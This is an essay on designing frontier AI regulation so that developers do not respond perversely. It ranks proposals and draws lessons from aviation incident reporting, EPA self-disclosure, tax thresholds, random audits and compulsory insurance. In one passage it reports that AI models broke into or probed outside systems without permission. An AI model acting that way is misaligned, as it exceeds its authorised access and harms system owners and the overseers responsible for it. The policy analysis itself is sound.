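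SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have barred developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so keeping a model inside the company would not by itself have avoided the ban. But the bill exempted use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation. If the agencies revived this provision, developers' easiest response might be to describe more internal work as evaluation. No such rule exists yet, and supporters can reply that agencies could tighten the wording faster than a legislature could amend a statute.

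### The cost of having no new rule

Companies can't respond perversely to a rule that doesn't exist, but the same four questions still apply. Testing little and releasing early may be the cheapest lawful course. A regulator might learn of the resulting danger only from the company or a victim, and creating a rule after a disaster would take time.

Some evidence about this course comes from AI companies. According to a roundup by Lau and colleagues, The New York Times reported in September that employees had told OpenAI executives that model testing was poorly supervised, and that the executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. That month AI companies also disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. SB 53 was in force at the time, so these events are better evidence of the limits of light regulation than of what would happen without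 any.

The White House has relied on voluntary measures. On September 29 the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to internal controls and independent external auditors. The same day's news and the earlier break-ins suggest why critics want more, but it is too soon to judge how well the companies will keep these promises. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Senator Mark Warner vowed to keep pushing his, one of the two (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

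Existing law can also discourage caution. After Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow development, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action alleging that both companies, along with Google and SpaceXAI, had violated antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. Even if the suit fails, the risk of such suits makes a joint pause more expensive.

A rule that might backfire can still be worth adopting. Suppose expected harm is 100 units with no rule, 70 if a proposed rule works and 120 if it backfires. With a 10 percent chance of backfire, the rule lowers expected harm to 75. It would be worse than no rule only if the chance of backfire were above 60 percent.

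### Ranking the proposals

The table ranks the options, by judgment rather than measurement, on how likely the cheapest lawful response to each is to leave the public in serious danger without anyone noticing and fixing the rule in time. This criterion is broader than the definition of a perverse response so that the table can include the option of doing nothing.

| Rank | Option | Response of most concern | Evidence | Could officials see it? | Who could repair it? |
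|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic pause based on a developer's own tests | Easier tests, or none near the line | Argued | Rarely | Usually a legislature |
| 2 | No new federal rule | Little testing and early release | Observed incidents under light rules | Often only after disclosure | Congress |
| 3 | Government testing before release | Longer internal use | Argued | Poorly | Congress |
| 4 | Anthropic's draft | Selling a model whose danger is not yet imminent | Argued | Partly, through evaluators | Congress |
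| 5 | FRONTIER Act | Hiring a lenient assessor | Observed in Gujarat; argued for AI | Partly, through repeat assessments | Commerce Department, in part |
| 6 | Strict product liability | Leaving risky uses to firms that cannot pay | Observed shift in older industries; argued for AI | Often | Courts and Congress |
| 7 | OpenAI's amendments | Watching mainly for the listed conduct | Argued | Partly | California's legislature |
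| Unranked | Newsom's order | Depends on the agencies' plans | Argued | Unknown | State agencies |

The automatic pause ranks first because developers can respond to it with little effort, in a way that hides the danger the rule was meant to reveal. Having no new rule comes next because developers would only have to follow existing laws, which set few minimum standards. Government testing ranks above Anthropic's draft because a long internal deployment could be hard for outsiders to see under government testing, while evaluators would at least examine the models under the draft.

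The FRONTIER Act ranks fifth because Commerce would receive every assessment directly, could order another one and could change some of the rules without Congress. The Gujarat experiment gives unusually good evidence that hired auditors can mislead, so the bill would rank nearer the top if Commerce never used those powers. Strict liability ranks lower because ignorance gives a developer little protection. OpenAI's amendments rank last because they would add a monitoring duty and leave the rest of SB 53 in place.

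## Which design features resist perverse responses?

A rule resists perverse responses when it gives companies less reason to respond dangerously or more reason to respond safely. The best real-world evidence comes from aviation, where agencies received many more hazard reports after they promised not to punish the people who sent them. The case for gradual thresholds, outcome checks and menus of obligations relies more on theoretical models. Each of these features has a drawback, and some work against each other.

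### Pilots' reports to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. Only that airline's pilots heard about it, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

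The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licenses, set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots did not trust it. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the program as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report's contents.

Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that a person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if four conditions hold:

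- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned about it.

The FAA cannot use the report as evidence, though it can act on what it learns from other sources. This protection does not cover reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA passes to investigators with the names attached.

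This kind of protection lowers the cost a company faces when it finds a hazard. In the earlier testing example, a reporting duty raised that cost to $4 million, and the company stopped testing. If protection cut it to $2 million, the test would be worth 10% × $3 million − $200,000 = $100,000 to the company, and it would start testing again.

People seem to report less when they lose protection. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA ran a program for reporting near misses between aircraft. According to Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, the FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, and reports fell so sharply that it gave up the program. When NASA took over the later program, reports rose about tenfold, though some of that increase may have come from pilots trusting NASA more rather than from immunity.

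Denmark's experience shows that confidentiality is important in incident reporting. In 1997 a freedom-of-information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the reports it received. The next year it received half as many as in 1996 (Christensen 2007, *Learning from Incidents*). Parliament changed the law in 2001. The new system required people to report incidents, banned officials from disclosing the reports, and protected people from prosecution based on their own reports, according to a Danish paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. The authority then received about 3,700 reports a year.

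More reports do not necessarily mean fewer crashes. NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has sent out over 8,150 safety alerts, but it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents these prevented.

### How immunity can be abused

NASA's program originally protected everyone involved in an incident if one person reported it. At least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. The head of the FAA told Congress that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency completed 324, which would mean immunity stopped about a quarter of the cases. A congressman replied that in 28 percent of the blocked cases, the real problem was that the FAA had not checked with NASA in time.

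In 1979 the FAA wanted to end immunity but settled for limiting it. Since then, only the person who files a report has been protected. The FAA still finishes its investigation and can record a violation, which counts against that person next time.

The FAA also has a disclosure program for airlines, and one of its inspectors misused it. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the inspector it had missed required checks for cracks in the fuselages of 46 aircraft. The inspector should have made sure Southwest grounded them. Instead he encouraged the airline to disclose the violation formally to avoid a penalty. The aircraft made 1,451 more flights over eight days, carrying about 145,000 passengers, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008). When Southwest checked the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

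The FAA's disclosure program required airlines to fix the cause of a violation, but the FAA kept accepting Southwest's disclosures while similar violations recurred. The Inspector General recommended that a second official approve each disclosure. A later FAA investigation found that the office overseeing Southwest had again accepted disclosures of events that did not qualify, including two accidents in 2019. These lapses don't show that the program made flying more dangerous, since without it Southwest might not have reported the violations.

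### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can reduce penalties for companies that report their own violations without letting them profit from those violations. It divides a penalty into one part for the seriousness of the violation and another for the money the company saved by breaking the law. A company that finds, reports and corrects its own violation can avoid the first part, but EPA can still collect the second.

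Suppose a factory saves $300,000 by running without a filter. The agency can fine it $300,000 to recover those savings, plus $500,000 for the seriousness of the violation. If the factory reports itself, it owes at most $300,000 instead of $800,000. If the agency waived both parts of the fine, the factory could skip the filter, confess and keep the savings.

The policy also rewards companies for auditing themselves regularly. A company that finds the violation through regular audits can avoid the whole $500,000, while one that finds it by chance still owes $125,000. EPA also says it will not routinely ask for audit reports, so companies have less reason to fear that their audits will be used as evidence against them.

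In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that companies were more likely to report themselves under this policy if regulators had recently inspected or penalized them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. So leniency seems to work best when companies also expect to be caught. Leniency also requires the agency to give up fines it might have collected and to check that companies fixed the problem.

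AI regulators could use the same approach for near misses. Herbosch writes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, under the EU's AI Act. He thinks unclear law may partly explain this, and he wants stronger incentives for voluntary reporting. Aviation's exclusions would also work well for AI, so a developer could get protection for reporting a harmless near miss but not for an incident that injured someone.

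Federal Rule of Evidence 407 similarly protects companies that make a product safer after an accident. Without it, a jury might take the change as an admission that the old version was unsafe. The rule bars plaintiffs from using later safety measures to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, but courts can still admit them for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. The rule covers only the repair itself, and many courts admit evidence from the internal investigation that led to it.

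Nobody has shown that companies make more repairs because of the rule that keeps later repairs out of evidence. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's version to strict liability claims. It doubted that a mass manufacturer would leave a defect in place and risk many more lawsuits just to avoid having a repair used as evidence against it. The rule can also prevent an injured person from using helpful evidence.

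### Gradual scales and several measures

In the earlier example of clustering, duties costing $5 million began all at once at 10²⁶ training operations. Suppose instead that they start at 5 × 10²⁵ operations and cost $1 million for each additional 10²⁵. The total at 10²⁶ is still $5 million, but developers behave differently.

| Size the developer would prefer (operations) | Size it chooses with one threshold | Size it chooses with a gradual scale |
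|---|---|---|
| 1.05 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1.025 × 10²⁶ |
| 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1.075 × 10²⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.175 × 10²⁶ |

With a single threshold at 10²⁶, exceeding it by 0.1% costs a developer $5 million. On the gradual scale, the same excess costs $10,000, so developers have no special reason to stop at 10²⁶. Every developer trims its model slightly, and a small cluster of models remains at 5 × 10²⁵, where the duties start.

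In December 2014, Britain removed sudden jumps from its tax on home purchases. Until then, a home sold for £250,000 carried a tax of £2,500, and one more pound on the price raised the tax to £7,500. Michael Best and Henrik Kleven found that sales clustered just below such jumps. The reform applied each higher rate only to the part of the price above its threshold, so the extra pound added five pence.

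Safety duties are harder to divide than a tax, because a company either hires an auditor or doesn't. But a law could phase them in, with five duties costing $1 million each that take effect at different model sizes. Models would then cluster just below five thresholds instead of one, but a developer would give up at most 7 × 10²⁴ operations to stay below any of them, compared with 1.6 × 10²⁵ for the single threshold. The law would also reach smaller developers and be harder to follow.

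A gradual scale doesn't help if training compute is a poor guide to danger. To address this, a law can use several measures, such as compute, test results and the number of users. The law is harder to evade if crossing the threshold on any one measure is enough for it to apply. America's first chip limits applied only to chips that met two conditions, so Nvidia avoided the limits by changing one. If either condition had been enough, Nvidia would have had to change both.

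An "either" test covers more harmless products. For example, a simple chatbot with 100 million users might fall under rules meant for dangerous models. The EU's AI Act handles this by letting the Commission weigh several measures, including benchmark results and the number of business users, when it decides whether to designate a model. That gives providers less certainty than a fixed formula would.

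### Clauses against avoidance

Lawmakers cannot foresee every way around a rule, so tax laws often include a general clause against avoidance. Since 2013 Britain's tax authority has been able to cancel the benefit of an "abusive" arrangement, meaning one that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. It must first ask an independent panel for an opinion. The narrow definition of "abusive" protects ordinary tax planning but also allows some avoidance.

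An AI law could similarly penalize a developer that shrank a model mainly to escape its duties. In the clustering example, a developer that would prefer 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations gains $3 million by stopping at the threshold. If the state could impose a $10 million penalty and would win 40 percent of such cases, the expected penalty would be $4 million, which exceeds the gain, so the developer would accept the duties.

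But another developer may have wanted a model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations all along. If that developer has a 5 percent chance of losing a case it should win, the clause costs it an expected $500,000 per model. Officials could reduce this cost by ruling on plans in advance, though they would need enough expert staff.

Motive is also a poor test for AI models. Training with less compute saves money, so a developer will nearly always have a business reason for it. The model is also just as dangerous whatever the reason. The Commission's power to designate a capable model works better because it doesn't depend on why the developer used less compute.

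### Random audits and checks on outcomes

Companies can prepare for an inspection they can predict. Suppose a safety framework contains 50 promises and an auditor has time to check five. If the auditor always checks the same five, the company can neglect the other 45. If the auditor picks five at random, a company that broke ten promises has a 69 percent chance of getting caught. A company that broke only one has a 10 percent chance, so random audits are much better at finding widespread neglect than at finding a single serious lapse.

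Brazil's federal government chose towns by lottery and audited how they spent federal money. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2018) estimated that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent. This is evidence that random audits can change behavior, although it concerns corruption rather than safety. Auditors also have to be independent, so the Gujarat experiment did not let factories choose their own.

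An outcome check tests for the harm itself, whether or not the company followed each rule. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) tested random audits and outcome checks together in a simulation. Each simulated market had 80 firms, which learned by trial and error and copied profitable rivals. The firms chose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. The table shows the share of firms just inside the legal limit and the harm to consumers, averaged over 30 runs.

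| Type of rule | Share of firms just inside the limit | Consumer harm (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 0.367 | 0.175 |
| Clear and fixed | 0.411 | 0.202 |
| Clear, with regular updates | 0.409 | 0.194 |
| Clear, with updates, random audit margins and outcome checks | 0.380 | 0.177 |

Clear, fixed rules led to more clustering and more harm than vague ones. Adding random audit margins and outcome checks to an updated rule reduced harm almost to the level under the vague rule, without raising the expected number of audits. The outcome checks accounted for most of the reduction. In a smaller set of runs, removing them raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random margins raised it only to 0.179. Increasing audits by a third without either feature left harm at 0.196.

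All these data are synthetic, and He did not fit the model to any real industry. He assumed that clear rules help firms adjust faster and copy each other's tricks, so part of the result follows from the assumptions. When the only effect of clarity was to make the regulator's measurements more precise, harm was 0.179 instead of about 0.201. The simulation also had no case without a rule, so it cannot show a perverse response in the strict sense.

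Outcome checks require observable outcomes. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives the example of requiring self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers. Under a plan she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the government would set such targets and license private regulators to work out the technical requirements. These regulators would have to keep showing that their methods met the targets.

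Judging developers by their accident records works best for accidents that happen often. A developer with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. For such risks, officials would have to count near misses, which they would depend on developers to report.

### Compulsory insurance

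Compulsory insurance can give a company with few assets a reason to prevent accidents it could never pay for. The contractor in the liability example would not spend $200,000 on a safeguard that cut the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. If the law required $100 million of insurance, a fair premium would be $3 million without the safeguard and $1 million with it, so the contractor would buy the safeguard to save $2 million. A safety floor on each company in the chain could require the safeguard directly, but only if the regulator knew which safeguard to require.

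Risk-based insurance pricing has worked for underground fuel tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), studied what happened after a state stopped paying for cleanups from a public fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance. The switch reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. Insurers could charge more for old or badly maintained tanks, which the fund had not done.

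AI insurers would have more trouble setting a fair price. If an insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it has to charge both the same, so being careful doesn't lower a developer's premium. Insurers are also unlikely to cover the largest disasters in full. Requiring insurance could shut out startups that pose little risk but can't find an insurer.

Insurance could become more important if AI agents began making contracts and running businesses on their own. Hadfield notes that if the law treated such agents as legal persons, they would need assets or insurance to pay claims against them.

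### Letting firms choose their obligations

Regulators often do not know how costly or how dangerous a particular firm's work is. Fryer points out that firms know this and act strategically. A standard idea in the economics of regulation is to offer firms a menu of obligations, so that each firm's choice reveals something about it.

Suppose a careful developer has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a serious incident and a careless one has a 10 percent chance. Each can choose outside testing, which costs $3 million a year, halves its chance of an incident, and lowers the penalty for an incident from $100 million to $10 million.

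| Developer | Expected yearly cost with testing | Expected yearly cost without testing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $3 million + 0.5% × $10 million = $3.05 million | 1% × $100 million = $1 million | No testing |
| Careless | $3 million + 5% × $10 million = $3.5 million | 10% × $100 million = $10 million | Testing |
| Careless, with only $20 million in assets | $3.5 million | 10% × $20 million = $2 million | No testing |

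The menu lets a careful developer skip an expensive test and leads a careless one to choose testing, so the regulator does not need to know which developers are careful. But a careless developer with few assets would also skip the test, because it could never pay the larger penalty attached to that option. The menu would therefore need compulsory insurance as well. It would also fail if a careless developer believed it was careful.

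Regulators have used menus mainly to control prices. In the 1990s, for example, the Federal Communications Commission let large telephone companies accept tighter price limits in return for keeping more of their profits. The evidence on menus for AI safety comes only from mathematical models.

### Scheduled review

A scheduled review limits how long a bad rule can last. Under the earlier formula, a rule that adds 10 units of harm a year does 100 units of harm if officials take ten years to notice and fix it, but only 30 if a review leads to a fix within three years. California's bag law had no scheduled review and went more than nine years without a fix.

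The International Center for Law & Economics wants future AI rules to have both regular reviews and sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A sunset forces lawmakers to decide whether to keep a rule, but the rule disappears if they can't agree. In July 2023, the federal program that required security measures at high-risk chemical plants lapsed because Congress did not renew it. A review without a sunset avoids that danger, but officials can ignore its findings. For example, the department that conducts California's yearly review of SB 53's definitions can only make recommendations.

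Frequent changes to a rule also impose costs on companies, which may put off expensive safety work if they expect another change. Frequent updates may also achieve little. In He's simulation, regular updates alone reduced harm slightly but barely reduced clustering, because firms moved to the new limit.

### Conflicts between the features

Clear rules help honest firms comply, but they also show other firms how close they can get to the limit. Bakers added sesame partly because nobody had told them how much cleaning was enough, but the firms in He's simulation caused more harm when they knew exactly where the limit was.

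A rule can address both problems by stating clearly what is certainly safe and less precisely what is barely legal. The sesame threshold that bakers want could work this way if the FDA judged everything above it case by case. Bakers would then cluster at a level the agency considers safe. This design requires regulators to know what is safe, and AI regulators often don't.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting frontier AI regulation mostly with broad principles and close oversight, then adding specific rules as regulators learn more. They assume that frontier developers can cope with the uncertainty this creates, which is more plausible for a company with billions in revenue than for a startup.

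Random audits raise a related fairness problem. He argues that officials should choose whom to inspect by chance but should not create hidden rules about what is legal. A bad outcome should normally lead to a review or the loss of a safe harbor, with a right to appeal, rather than automatic liability.

Outcome checks can also undermine protected reporting. If every reported near miss brings a stricter audit, developers have a reason not to report. In aviation, NASA addresses this problem by collecting the reports and keeping them from the FAA's enforcement staff, but this leaves the agency with the power to punish less informed.

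Confidentiality makes people more willing to report but makes it harder for the public to see whether officials are doing their jobs. The public learned about Southwest's uninspected aircraft because two FAA inspectors blew the whistle. Hadfield proposes a register of frontier models that only the government could see, and says separate rules could require public disclosure. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so a developer that stayed off the register would lose customers.

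Denmark keeps individual aviation reports secret but publishes a yearly anonymous summary that analyzes the problems and describes the authority's response. That works in aviation because thousands of people file reports. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so even an anonymous account of a major incident could reveal the company involved. If officials removed enough detail to prevent that, other developers might not learn how to avoid the same mistake.
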